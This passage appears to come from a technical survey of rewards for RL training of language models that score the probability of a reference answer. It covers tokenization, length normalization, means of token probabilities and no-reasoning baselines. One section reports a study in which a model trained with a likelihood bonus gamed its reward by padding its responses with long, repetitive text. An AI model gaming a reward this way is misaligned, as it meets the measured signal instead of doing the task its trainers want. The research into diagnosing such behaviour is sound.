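In RLPR, Yu and colleagues instead replace the text between the answer tags, excluding the surrounding spaces, with the reference, so the join comes after the opening tag's final bracket. Spaces can cause the same trouble there, because many tokenizers attach a space to the word that follows, which makes " kelvin" and "kelvin" different tokens. An implementation that tokenized the space and the reference separately would score a sequence that the model rarely produces.

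### Several tokenizations of one string

Even with a clean join, the scoring pass covers only one of the ways to spell the answer. Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?*, give the example of a vocabulary containing a, ab, b, c, ca and cab. The string "cab" then has four tokenizations: cab, ca/b, c/ab and c/a/b. The probability that the model writes a string s is the sum over every token sequence T that spells it:

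$$P(s \mid x, z) = \sum_{T \to s} \pi(T \mid x, z).$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the standard tokenization alone can only underestimate it. This slightly qualifies the justification for VeriFree's reward. The sequence probability equals the expected reward of an exact-match checker if the checker compares tokens, but a checker that compares text would also accept other tokenizations of the same text.

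The full sum is usually impractical to compute. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) calculate that their abstract has more than $10^{267}$ tokenizations under Llama 2's vocabulary, and prove that computing the sum exactly is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Researchers therefore estimate it by importance sampling. They draw tokenizations from a distribution Q that is easier to sample from, divide each one's probability under the model by its probability under Q, and average the results.

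These estimates suggest that the gap is small. Cao and Rimell (2021), in *You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations*, trained models on news text and scored 128 tokenizations of each document. Counting the alternatives lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by about 0.3% on English news and by up to 1.9% on abstracts of scientific papers. Chirkova and colleagues tested GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Log-likelihood usually improved by less than 0.5%, but for GPT-2 the gain reached 1.6% on Twitter posts and 2.0% on transcribed speeches, and for BLOOM it reached 1.0% on C++ code. The gap tended to be wider for long, complex words.

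The percentages from the two studies measure different things. Cao and Rimell's 1.9% is a drop in perplexity per word, from 179.2 to 175.9. That is equivalent to a rise of about 0.019 in log-probability per word, from −5.19, which is an improvement of under 0.4% on Chirkova and colleagues' scale.

Such gaps barely matter for a short reference answer. If its log-probability is −4, a 0.5% improvement adds 0.02, which multiplies the sequence probability by 1.02. For a long answer with a log-probability of −200, the same percentage improvement adds 1, which multiplies the sequence probability by 2.7.

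Individual words can differ greatly from the average. For "Hypnopaturist", Geh and colleagues found that the standard tokenization, Hyp/nop/atu/rist, had only 0.04% of the string's probability, while Hyp/no/patu/rist had 99.5%. For "tongueless", the standard tokenization had 47% and the more natural tongue/less had 52%. Models also produced more non-standard tokenizations as they generated longer texts, mostly in code and in languages other than English. A reference answer containing a rare drug name or a line of code is therefore more likely than 8/5 to have its probability underestimated when only the standard tokenization is scored.

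*Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization* (Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to distrust the importance-sampling estimates. Pohl and colleagues computed a lower bound on the total probability of all non-standard tokenizations by adding up the probabilities of distinct ones. Geh and colleagues' importance-sampling method gave an estimate below this bound in 52% to 83% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Pohl and colleagues still agree that the standard tokenization has most of the probability, and they found that using it to choose answers was nearly always more accurate. On the ARC science questions, the largest Gemma 3 model they tested was right 93.4% of the time when it chose by the standard tokenization and 81.1% when it chose by the non-standard ones alone.

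Their method could be adapted to correct a reward with little computation. Much of the remaining probability belongs to sequences that split just one token of the standard tokenization in two. With Llama 2's vocabulary, whose longest token has 16 characters, a six-token answer has at most 90 such variants. The software could score all of them without generating any text and add their probabilities to that of the standard tokenization. This would recover part of the answer string's missing probability, but would give no credit to equivalent wordings.

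As with wording, an underestimate matters most when it differs between traces. Cao and Rimell found a mechanism that could cause such a difference. On news text, the average loss (the negative log-probability) was 4.19 for a word's first occurrence in a document, 2.59 for a repeat with the same tokens, and 16.69 for a repeat with different tokens. A model can thus copy an answer from its reasoning much more easily if the reference has the same tokens. Suppose one trace ends with " kelvin" and another with "(kelvin)". If the reference follows an opening brace, its tokens may match only the second.

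That penalty would probably be much smaller than the one Cao and Rimell measured. They drew their tokenizations at random, so many would have been unusual for the model, whereas ordinary text often contains the same word both with and without a leading space. Sensitivity to tokenization also depends on the language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), which compares standard, random and character-by-character tokenizations of the same strings.

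### Dividing by tokens, characters or bytes

The average log-probability divides by the number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer. Suppose two models assign a string the same log-probability, −1.8. If one model's tokenizer splits the string into three tokens and the other's splits it into six, the averages are −0.6 and −0.3. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) notes more generally that step-by-step predictions are not directly comparable across tokenization schemes.

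Training a single model uses only one tokenizer, and every trace for a question is scored on the same reference, so dividing by the token count n scales all of that question's rewards equally. GRPO cancels this factor, but RLOO does not, so a question gets less weight under RLOO if the tokenizer splits its answer into many tokens.

The mean token probability, which RLPR uses, has a more serious problem, because the tokenizer can change which trace wins. Suppose that the reference is "12 kelvin", and compare two traces under a tokenizer that keeps "kelvin" whole and one that splits it into two equally probable halves:

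| | Trace C | Trace D |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "12" | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Probability of "kelvin" after "12" | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Sequence probability | 0.225 | 0.30 |
| Mean, "kelvin" as one token | 0.575 | 0.55 |
| Mean, "kelvin" as two tokens | 0.63 | 0.67 |

When "kelvin" is split into two tokens, it contributes two of the three terms in the mean instead of one of two, so trace D overtakes trace C. Splitting doesn't change the probability of the string after either trace, so the first three rewards in common use would rank D above C with or without the split.

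Measuring length in a unit that does not depend on the tokenizer is the usual remedy when comparing scores. Cao and Rimell divide by the number of words between spaces, since their sampled tokenizations differ in length. Chirkova and colleagues use bits per character, where |s| is the number of characters:

$$\mathrm{BPC}(s) = -\frac{\log_2 P(s)}{|s|}.$$

The choice of unit has more effect in multiple-choice evaluation, where the options are different strings. For example, suppose one 12-character option has two tokens and a log-probability of −3, and another has four tokens and a log-probability of −4. The second option scores higher per token (−1.0 against −1.5), but the first scores higher per character (−0.25 against −0.33). Dividing by tokens favors the second option only because the tokenizer split it into more pieces. Dividing by bytes gives the same result as dividing by characters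 for plain English, but the common encoding UTF-8 uses three bytes for most Chinese characters, so dividing by bytes brings a Chinese option's score closer to zero.

In training with RLOO, dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would change only how much each question counts. It would not fix the mean token probability either, because "kelvin" would still add one or two terms to the sums behind the table, depending on how it is tokenized, and the ranking would still flip. Averaging the probabilities of characters instead of tokens would remove this dependence on tokenization. *Transducing Language Models* cites an algorithm that turns a token-based model into one over characters, which could supply these probabilities with extra computation. However, most characters inside a word are easy to predict, so the few that depend on the reasoning would count for less in the average.

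### Wrappers, units and other formatting

Formatting adds tokens, most of them predictable, that have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose the software scores `\boxed{8/5}` instead of 8/5, and the wrapper adds five tokens, each with probability 1. The sequence probabilities from the first example, 0.684 for the sound trace and 0.144 for the flawed one, stay the same. The mean token probabilities rise from 0.88 and 0.63 to 0.96 and 0.86, so the gap shrinks from 0.25 to 0.09. The order of the traces doesn't change, and GRPO restores the size of the gap, but RLOO does not.

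A single unexpected formatting token has the opposite effect. If the reference is `\frac{8}{5}`, the model might give the backslash a probability of 0.01 after a plain-text trace and 0.6 after an equally sound trace in LaTeX. If the other six tokens are certain once the backslash is there, the sequence probability differs by a factor of 60 between the traces, while the mean token probability is 0.86 after the plain-text trace and 0.94 after the LaTeX one. Group comparison removes neither difference. JSON can cause the same problem because this data format puts text but not numbers in quotation marks. An opening quotation mark may be very unlikely after a trace that treats 1.6 as a number.

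Scoring the closing brace along with the answer prevents false credit for longer wrong answers, but it also penalizes harmless additions such as units. Suppose the reference is 12 and a wrong trace concludes that the answer is 12.5. If the score covers only the characters "12", this trace may receive 0.95, because its wrong answer starts with the right one. Including the brace corrects this, since the model will give a brace after "12" a very low probability. But the brace is also improbable after a sound trace that ends in "12 kPa", if the question already specifies the unit and the reference omits it.

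One question in VeriFree's training data asks which objects astronomers use with the period-luminosity relation to determine distances. The trained model answered "Cepheid variables", while the reference was "cepheid variable stars", with a lowercase c, a singular "variable" and an extra word. Each of these differences can lower the reward, although none has anything to do with astronomy.

Training removes some of this noise by itself. Yu and colleagues report that their model quickly learned to follow the required response structure, after which the tags are predictable. A fixed template cannot make conventions inside the answer predictable if the dataset is inconsistent, for example when only some references include units.

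### The test of three prompt templates

Yu and colleagues tested whether format instructions affect the outcome of training. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on VeriFree's dataset with three templates. The first was VeriFree's own, which asks for answer tags and `\boxed{}`. The second, from DeepSeek-R1, puts the reasoning and the answer in separate tags. The third moves the format requirement into the user's message.

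RLPR's average over seven benchmarks was similar with all three templates, and its responses converged to similar lengths. VeriFree was much more sensitive to the template. With its own template, its average dropped by 8.0 points at step 400.

VeriFree did surprisingly badly with the template its developers designed, but this result does not seem to hold generally. When Yu and colleagues used VeriFree to train the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the original template worked better than their own. Zhou and colleagues also used the original template for all their Qwen3 models, which improved substantially.

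An unlikely formatting token lowers a product of token probabilities proportionally more than it lowers their mean, which could explain the contrast at 3 billion parameters. But the test compares whole training methods, and RLPR also subtracts a no-reasoning baseline, discards questions whose rewards vary little, and has no reference-answer term. Any of these differences could have stabilized its training. An experiment to isolate the role of formatting would have to change only how the reward combines token probabilities, and measure the probabilities of the wrapper tokens under each template.

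## Answer length and averaging over tokens

The sequence probability of a reference answer is the product of its token probabilities, each at most 1, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If a trace gives every token a probability of 0.9, an answer of n tokens has a sequence probability of $0.9^n$, which is 0.48 for 7 tokens, 0.12 for 20 and about 0.00003 for 100.

Real long answers can be much harder to predict than that. Kwiatkowski and colleagues had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model reason about mathematical statements and then scored the reference proofs. Before training, the average log-probability was about −1.29 per token, equivalent to a probability of 0.28 for each token. At that rate, a 100-token proof has a probability of about $10^{-56}$.

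### Why long answers give almost no signal

A sequence probability can be tiny even when the reasoning is good. Suppose a 100-token explanation has 15 places where the model is equally likely to write either of two words, and all its other tokens are certain. VeriFree's reward is then $2^{-15}$, or about 0.00003, even if every version the model might write is correct.

The near-zero reward weakens both terms of VeriFree's gradient. The reasoning term depends on differences between the rewards of traces, which cannot exceed the largest reward. The reference-answer term is weighted by the sequence probability. A model that starts with almost no chance of writing a long reference therefore gets almost no training signal to write it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues predicted this from the formula, and their training runs on long answers confirmed it.

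GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the size of the differences but not their pattern. Consider four traces, each of which gives every token of the reference the same probability:

| | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Trace 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability per token | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Sequence probability, 7 tokens | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| GRPO advantage, 7 tokens | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.42 | 1.37 |
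| Sequence probability, 100 tokens (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.28 | 0.87 | 2.66 | 8.02 |
| GRPO advantage, 100 tokens | −0.88 | −0.68 | −0.10 | 1.66 |

With 7 tokens, the advantages are spread almost evenly. With 100 tokens, each step of 0.01 per token multiplies the sequence probability by about three, so the best trace dominates the group and the second-best gets a slightly negative advantage. Adding a constant of 0.0001 to GRPO's denominator would also reduce the largest advantage at 100 tokens from 1.66 to 0.39. Under RLOO, the largest advantage is about 0.07 with 7 tokens and 0.00007 with 100.

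### The seven-token filter

VeriFree's main experiments used only questions whose reference answers had fewer than seven tokens, a range where the product of token probabilities works. At 0.9 per token, a six-token answer still has a sequence probability of 0.53. Zhou and colleagues said they applied this filter to improve data quality and reduce the size of the dataset. They also used a 72-billion-parameter model to remove low-quality questions, which left about 61,000.

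Yu and colleagues interpret the filter as a remedy for an unstable reward. A single very improbable token is enough to make the whole product tiny, and a longer answer is more likely to contain one. For example, if each token independently has a 2% chance of being very improbable, a six-token answer has an 11% chance of containing at least one such token, and a 100-token answer has an 87% chance.

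The filter limits training to questions whose answers are numbers, names or short phrases. It removes most definitions and explanations, for which a reward that needs no checker would be most useful. Yu and colleagues started from the same collection of questions but set no limit on answer length, and trained on about 78,000 non-mathematical questions.

### Sums and averages of log-probabilities

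Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, which grows in proportion to the answer's length. If each token has probability 0.9, the log-probability is −0.74 for 7 tokens and −10.5 for 100. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes the same pattern in a measure of how varied a model's outputs are, where probability falls exponentially with length and negative log-probability rises linearly.

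The summed log-probability still works as a reward for long answers. In the example with 100 tokens, the four traces have log-probabilities of −12.8, −11.7, −10.5 and −9.4. Their GRPO advantages are −1.35, −0.44, 0.45 and 1.34, almost the same as the advantages from the sequence probability of the 7-token answer.

The drawback is that longer answers produce more negative rewards and larger reward differences between traces. Suppose two questions have reference answers of 5 and 50 tokens, and for each question, one of two traces gives every reference token a log-probability 0.1 higher than the other trace does. The two traces' rewards then differ by 0.5 for the short answer and by 5 for the long one. RLOO therefore gives the second question ten times as much weight in the update, although the improvement per token is the same.

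Dividing by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability, which differs by 0.1 in both cases. Malinin and Gales popularized this step in 2020 for comparing a model's uncertainty across outputs of different lengths. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) calls it an ad hoc solution. One reason to agree is that the exponential of the average is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of writing the answer. If a model chooses equally among four two-token strings, each has a probability of 0.25 but a geometric mean of 0.5, so the four geometric means add up to 2 instead of 1.

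In training, averaging over an answer's tokens changes only how much each question counts. Summing their log-probabilities gives every token in the dataset the same weight, as ordinary pretraining does, while averaging them gives every question the same weight. Suppose one answer has 2 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.1, and another has 98 tokens with an average of −1.0. The average over all tokens is −0.98, because the long answer contributes nearly all of them. The average over the two answers is −0.55. The better choice depends on whether a long answer should count for more than a short one.

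Summing or averaging over tokens makes little difference on short mathematical answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models on each of two datasets with RLOO, using the sum in some runs and the average in others. When the trained models always chose the most probable next token, the accuracies with the sum and the average differed by less than one percentage point for every combination of model and dataset.

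### When division by length matters under GRPO

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels this difference in question weights. Yu and colleagues therefore call length normalization redundant for GRPO, but say it could be crucial for algorithms such as REINFORCE++, which does not normalize within a question's group.

This is true of dividing a sum by n, but not of taking the nth root of a product. The root changes the relative gaps between rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot undo that. For the 100-token answer above, the nth roots of the sequence probabilities are 0.88, 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91, so their GRPO advantages are evenly spaced, while the advantages computed from the raw products are not.

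Dividing by n also matters when an algorithm compares rewards between questions, as RLPR's standard-deviation filter does. If the reward were the sum of the token probabilities instead of their mean, its standard deviation would be n times as large. Questions with long answers would then pass the filter more easily, even though GRPO would later cancel the factor of n for those that passed.

A reward with a fixed-size component causes another exception. *P2S* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step of a trace, and scores the last step by the summed log-probability of the reference answer. A badly formatted response gets a reward of −1. If no response to a question is correct, each well-formatted response gets a weighted average of its step scores.

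Suppose the last step's score is the whole reward and the model gives each reference token a probability of 0.8. A well-formatted response then scores −0.89 if the reference has four tokens, which is better than the −1 for bad formatting. If the reference has six tokens, the response scores −1.34, which is worse. GRPO cannot correct this because the ranking has changed. The average log-probability would be −0.22 in both cases. Including the earlier steps' scores would move the point at which the ranking flips, but the last step's score would still depend on the length of the reference.

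GRPO's rescaling also does not apply to the reference-answer term. With the summed log-probability, this term's gradient is a sum over the reference tokens, so for a long answer it can outweigh the reasoning term, whose advantages stay about the same size. Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps the ratio between the two terms steadier.

### Geometric and arithmetic means

Averaging the log-probabilities and averaging the probabilities both correct for length, but they respond very differently to an improbable token. Yu and colleagues give an example of two three-token answers whose probabilities differ only at the first token. The table adds the geometric mean to their comparison:

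| | Probabilities 0.01, 0.7, 0.9 | Probabilities 0.05, 0.7, 0.9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.0063 | 0.0315 | 5 |
| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.32 | 1.7 |
| Mean token probability | 0.537 | 0.550 | 1.02 |

When one token's probability changes, the geometric mean changes according to the ratio of the new probability to the old, and the arithmetic mean according to the difference between them. In a three-token answer, raising one token from 0.01 to 0.05 multiplies the geometric mean by the cube root of 5, as would any other fivefold increase. The same change adds 0.04/3 to the arithmetic mean, as would raising a token from 0.90 to 0.94.

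The arithmetic mean's weaker response can be an advantage or a drawback, depending on why the first token is improbable. If the model prefers a synonym, the difference between 0.01 and 0.05 is mostly noise, and a reward that barely changes with it is better. If the first token is the part of the answer that the reasoning should determine, the same difference may be the only sign that one trace is closer to the right answer than the other. A token with probability zero reduces the geometric mean to zero, but in an n-token answer it lowers the arithmetic mean by at most 1/n, so a 100-token answer with one such token can still score 0.99.

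Suppose the model samples one token at each position of the reference, and the software replaces any wrong token with the correct one before the model samples the next. The mean token probability is also the expected fraction of these sampled tokens that are correct. It therefore gives partial credit, whereas the sequence probability is the chance of getting every token right.

Yu and colleagues argue that partial credit is useful even where a checker is available, because if the reference answer is 200, 199 is generally a better answer than 1. But token probabilities do not measure numerical distance. With one token per digit, a trace that concludes 201 would probably get more credit than one that concludes 199, although both are equally close to 200. This is because 201 shares its first two digits with 200, while 199 shares none. When Yu and colleagues combined this reward with a rule-based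 checker on mathematical data, accuracy rose from 44.8% to 48.8% on TheoremQA, a set of science and mathematics problems that require theorems, but fell from 50.0% to 49.0% on Minerva, a set of quantitative problems.

### RLPR's test without token averaging

The strongest evidence for averaging comes from an ablation in which Yu and colleagues replaced the mean token probability with what they call the naive sequence likelihood. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLPR and with three altered versions of it:

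| Method | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| RLPR without the no-reasoning baseline | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| RLPR without the standard-deviation filter | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| RLPR without token averaging | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Removing token averaging lowered scores by about 22 points on each benchmark, while each of the other changes lowered them by less than 3. Training with the unaveraged reward also made the model worse than it was before training.

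The paper is inconsistent about which reward replaced the average in the ablation, and what the ablation shows about the two kinds of mean depends on this. The paper defines the sequence likelihood as the nth root of the product, which is the geometric mean. But in describing the ablation, Yu and colleagues write that a token probability of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-5}$ can make a tenfold difference to the reward, which is true of the raw product. With the nth root, the same change in a ten-token answer would multiply the reward by only 1.26. They also compare the ablated reward with VeriFree's, which is the raw product. On the front page of their code repository, they mention "naive likelihood" but give no formula.

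The ablated reward was therefore more likely the raw product, though the paper does not confirm this. If so, the ablation shows that an unnormalized product fails on a dataset with no length limit, and the geometric mean might have avoided much of the loss. If the reward was instead the nth root of the product, then the geometric mean itself trained badly, which would be surprising because Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained models successfully on its logarithm. One run with each reward would distinguish the two explanations.

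Yu and colleagues also ran VeriFree, which uses the raw product but excludes long answers, on the same base model. It reached 47.6% on TheoremQA and 49.0% on Minerva. This fits the first reading, since the product evidently can improve a model when the answers are short. But VeriFree also has a reference-answer term and a different training set, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

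RLPR's filter may have made the loss worse. Under the raw product, questions with long answers get rewards close to zero after every trace, so the standard deviation of their rewards is very low. The filter would discard most of these questions, leaving a smaller and less varied training set.

A separate test of reward quality avoids this ambiguity. Yu and colleagues sampled eight responses per question from a publicly released model, had people mark them as right or wrong, and kept 50 general and 50 mathematical questions that had both right and wrong responses. On both sets, the mean token probability separated right responses from wrong ones better than the likelihood did. They ranked responses within each question, where the raw product and its nth root always give the same ranking. So the result favors the arithmetic mean whichever form of likelihood they used, although it comes from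 one model and 100 questions.

### Later tokens that need no reasoning

Averaging corrects for the number of tokens but weights every token equally, however informative it is. In the scoring pass, the model predicts each token of the reference from the correct earlier tokens. Given the first part of a name, it can often predict the rest regardless of the conclusion in the trace.

Suppose the reference is a five-token surname, and each of the last four tokens has a probability of 0.99 once the first is in place. One trace leads to the wrong person and gives the first token a probability of 0.02. Another leads to the right person and gives it 0.80.

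| | First token at 0.02 | First token at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.019 | 0.77 |
| Geometric mean | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Mean token probability | 0.80 | 0.95 |

The sequence probability rises fortyfold, but the mean token probability rises only from 0.80 to 0.95. A trace that points to the wrong person receives more than four-fifths of the reward of a trace that points to the right one. GRPO can scale the gap back up to full size, but it also amplifies any noise from the other four tokens, so some methods weight the tokens unequally.

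The compressed gap can also cause RLPR's filter to remove useful questions from training. If half of the traces name the right person and half name the wrong one, the standard deviation of the mean token probability is 0.08. It would be 0.39 if the surname were a single token with the same probabilities of 0.02 and 0.80. The filter is therefore more likely to discard the question when the tokenizer splits the name, although the traces are equally informative either way.

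Measurements on other kinds of text suggest that predictable later tokens are common. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, recorded token probabilities in generated responses. The average log-probability rose with a token's position in the response and with its distance from the last punctuation mark. They attribute the rise to the additional context available to later tokens. To compare candidate responses fairly, they multiply each token's probability by a factor that shrinks with both distances:

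$$\tilde p_t = p_t \, e^{-\beta_{\text{seq}} t} \, e^{-\beta_{\text{sent}} d_t}.$$

Here t is the token's position, $d_t$ is its distance from the last sentence-ending punctuation mark, and the two β values set how quickly the factor shrinks. A cap on the result keeps very confident tokens from dominating the score.

*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern within reasoning steps. Four large models wrote a total of 16,000 solutions to 800 mathematics problems, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored them. The first token of a step tended to be much less probable than the rest. The 8-token step "But again, only some cases are covered" had a log-probability of −6.69 for its first token and an average of −2.15 per token. A 67-token step that also began with "But again" had −5.48 for its first token but averaged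 −0.41.

These examples show that averaging does not make scores independent of length. If the first token has log-probability a and each of the others has b, then the average over n tokens is

$$b + \frac{a-b}{n}.$$

With a = −6 and b = −0.4, the average is −1.10 for 8 tokens and −0.49 for 60. Averaging therefore replaces the sum's bias toward short texts with a bias toward long ones. Wang and colleagues found that choosing training examples by their average log-probability selected solutions with longer steps, and that correcting for this bias produced better-trained models.

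For a reference-likelihood reward, this length preference matters when different questions are compared, since all traces of one question are scored against the same reference. Within a question, the more serious problem is that the average gives little weight to the token that determines the answer. Wang and colleagues improved their selection by leaving the first token of each reasoning step out of the average. An improbable first token there often marks one of several ways to continue, such as "But" or "Wait", but in a short reference answer it may be the answer itself. Leaving out the first token would therefore be the wrong correction for the surname, because it would remove the only token that depends on the reasoning.

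Both sets of measurements concern text that models generated, so they don't establish how probabilities change along reference answers from a dataset. A short reference also follows a trace that may be hundreds of tokens long, so a few more tokens add little to the context. The gain for later tokens should come mostly from what the answer's first tokens reveal. That gain is large for a name but can be small for a number such as 154.55, where each digit may depend on the calculation.

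### Text that the model can lengthen

The length of a reference answer is fixed before training, so the policy can change how probable the reference is but cannot raise the average by adding tokens that are easy to predict. If the reward is the average likelihood of the policy's own text, the policy can raise it by adding such tokens.

Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B to answer requests with added constraints, such as a required number of words, and used a program to check the constraints. They suspected that training on the checker alone would lead the model to neglect the request itself, so they added a bonus for responses that met at least one constraint. The bonus was 0.1 times the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities under a frozen copy of the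 original model, which was given only the request.

| | Before training | Checker only | Checker and likelihood bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | −1.50 | −5.91 | −0.68 |
| Response length in tokens | 485 | 152 | 1,677 |
| Response quality, from 1 to 10 | 3.98 | 2.16 | 1.91 |

The bonus made the responses very repetitive and more than three times as long as before training. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. Most of the loss of quality occurred with the checker alone, so that loss can't be attributed to the bonus. However, the bonus did not prevent it, and the model found a way to raise its likelihood without giving better answers.

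Repetition raises the reward only because log-probability is averaged over tokens. If the first 485 tokens kept their average log-probability of −1.50, another 1,192 tokens averaging −0.35 would bring the overall average to −0.68. The summed log-probability would fall from about −730 to −1,140, since every added token that is not certain lowers it. Rewarding the sum would therefore give the policy an incentive to write as little as possible.

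The bonus was small. A rise in average log-probability from −1.50 to −0.68 increases it from 0.02 to 0.05, while the checker gives up to 1. But Yoon and colleagues trained with GRPO, and when all responses to a request satisfy the checker equally, only the bonus distinguishes them. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so those small differences get full weight. This may explain how the bonus had such a large effect.

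Their own method replaces the bonus with a fixed one for responses whose likelihood falls within a range. The original model's response to the request with its constraints sets the lower end, and its response to the request alone sets the upper end. A response above the upper end gets no reward, even if it satisfies every constraint. Responses averaged 550 tokens and 4.01 for quality with this rule, compared with 780 tokens and 3.51 without the upper limit.

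## Subtracting the likelihood without reasoning

Much of a reference answer's score does not depend on the reasoning. Whatever the trace, predictable tokens raise the score and unusual wording lowers it. An obvious correction is to score the answer again without any reasoning, and to reward only the improvement over this no-reasoning baseline.

### Dividing by the probability in a neutral context

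The idea is older than reference-likelihood rewards. Holtzman and colleagues proposed a version of it for multiple-choice tests, as a remedy for surface form competition. They divide the probability of each answer y after the question x by its probability after a short neutral text, which shows only what kind of text should follow:

$$\mathrm{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}.$$

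The logarithm of this ratio is called domain-conditional pointwise mutual information. The neutral text is "because" for a question beginning "The bar closed because", and "? the answer is:" for the CommonsenseQA benchmark. A rare phrase has a low probability in both contexts, so its rarity mostly cancels. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.002 after the question about submerging oneself and 0.00001 after the neutral text, its ratio is 200. If "puddle" has probabilities 0.004 and 0.0001, its ratio is only 40, even though it is more probable after the question.

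Dividing by the answer's probability without context would be simpler, but Holtzman and colleagues found that these estimates "vary wildly". GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not trained to score an excerpt without the text before it, and many answers are very rare on the web.

The ratio beat the other scoring methods on most of the datasets they tried, sometimes by a wide margin. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3 model on five of them:

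| Dataset | Probability | Average log-probability | Ratio | Neutral context alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 | 10.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 | 16.3 |
| COPA | 85.2 | 82.8 | 89.2 | 56.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 | 36.2 |
| HellaSwag | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 | 43.5 |

The last column gives the accuracy of choosing the answer that is most probable after the neutral text, without seeing the question. These accuracies suggest why the method helps on some datasets and hurts on others. On OpenBookQA, this choice is right only 10.6% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The correct answers there tend to be uncommon strings, and dividing corrects for that. On HellaSwag, the same choice is right 43.5% of the time, so an ending's probability after the neutral text helps identify the right one, and dividing removes that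 information.

In a multiple-choice test, the division can change which option scores highest, because the options are different strings and each has its own denominator. In training, every trace for a question is scored on the same string, so they all share one denominator.

### RLPR's version

Yu and colleagues apply the idea to a training reward in RLPR. They compute the mean token probability of the reference answer twice, once after the trace (r) and once directly after the question (r′). They treat r as the sum of a contribution from the reasoning and a contribution from other factors, such as the question and the reference answer. If r′ measures the other factors, then subtracting it leaves the reasoning:

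$$\hat r = \mathrm{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1).$$

Clipping replaces any value below 0 with 0 and any value above 1 with 1. Two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1, so only the lower limit has an effect, and the reward is the larger of r − r′ and 0.

In the earlier example of the five-token surname, the correction removes the wrong trace's reward but slightly narrows the gap between the right and wrong traces. The last four tokens each have probability 0.99 once the first is in place. Suppose the model gives the first token a probability of 0.05 without reasoning, so that r′ is 0.802. The trace that leads to the right person has r = 0.952, and the trace that leads to the wrong one has r = 0.796, which is more than four-fifths as much. Subtraction and clipping reduce these rewards to 0.150 and 0. The gap falls from 0.156 to 0.150, so an algorithm that learns from the gap gains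 nothing from the correction.

### Differences, log-ratios and relative gains

An awkward wording more often divides an answer's probability by some factor than takes a fixed amount off it, but subtracting probabilities corrects only for a fixed amount. Suppose reasoning raises the sequence probability of a plainly worded answer from 0.2 to 0.8, a gain of 0.6. If the dataset's wording is a hundred times less likely, the same reasoning raises the probability from 0.002 to 0.008, a gain of 0.006. The log-ratio, log(0.8/0.2), is 1.39 for both wordings, so using the log-ratio removes the factor completely.

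*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses a log-ratio as the reward for training models on ordinary text. Before predicting the next token, the model writes a short chain of thought. The reward is the log-probability the model gives the actual next token given the chain of thought, minus the log-probability a slightly older version of the model gives the same token without it. Averaged over the possible next tokens, this reward equals how much the chain of thought reduces prediction error (cross-entropy).

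Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, measure the gain in perplexity instead. Their model reads information about a novel and writes a plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the original model then scores the real chapter with and without the plan. Perplexity (PPL) is the exponential of the negative average log-probability, so lower values are better. Their measure, called VR-CLI, is the percentage by which the plan a lowers the perplexity of the chapter y:

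$$I = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, a)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}\right) = 100\left(1 - e^{-\Delta}\right),$$

where Δ is the gain in average log-probability per token. For small gains, I is about 100Δ. A gain of 2% sounds small, but in a chapter of 2,000 tokens it raises the log-probability of the whole text by about 40, which makes the text more than $10^{17}$ times as likely.

The three measures weigh the same change very differently. For an answer of a single token:

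| Probability without and with reasoning | Difference | Log-ratio | Relative perplexity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.0099 | 4.61 | 99% |
| 0.40 → 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 20% |
| 0.90 → 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.50 → 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −25% |
| 0.01 → 0.0001 | −0.0099 | −4.61 | −9,900% |

The difference stays small even when reasoning makes a very unlikely answer a hundred times more likely. The log-ratio gives equal and opposite values to a rise and a fall by the same factor. The relative gain cannot exceed 100%, but a single bad trace can make it hugely negative.

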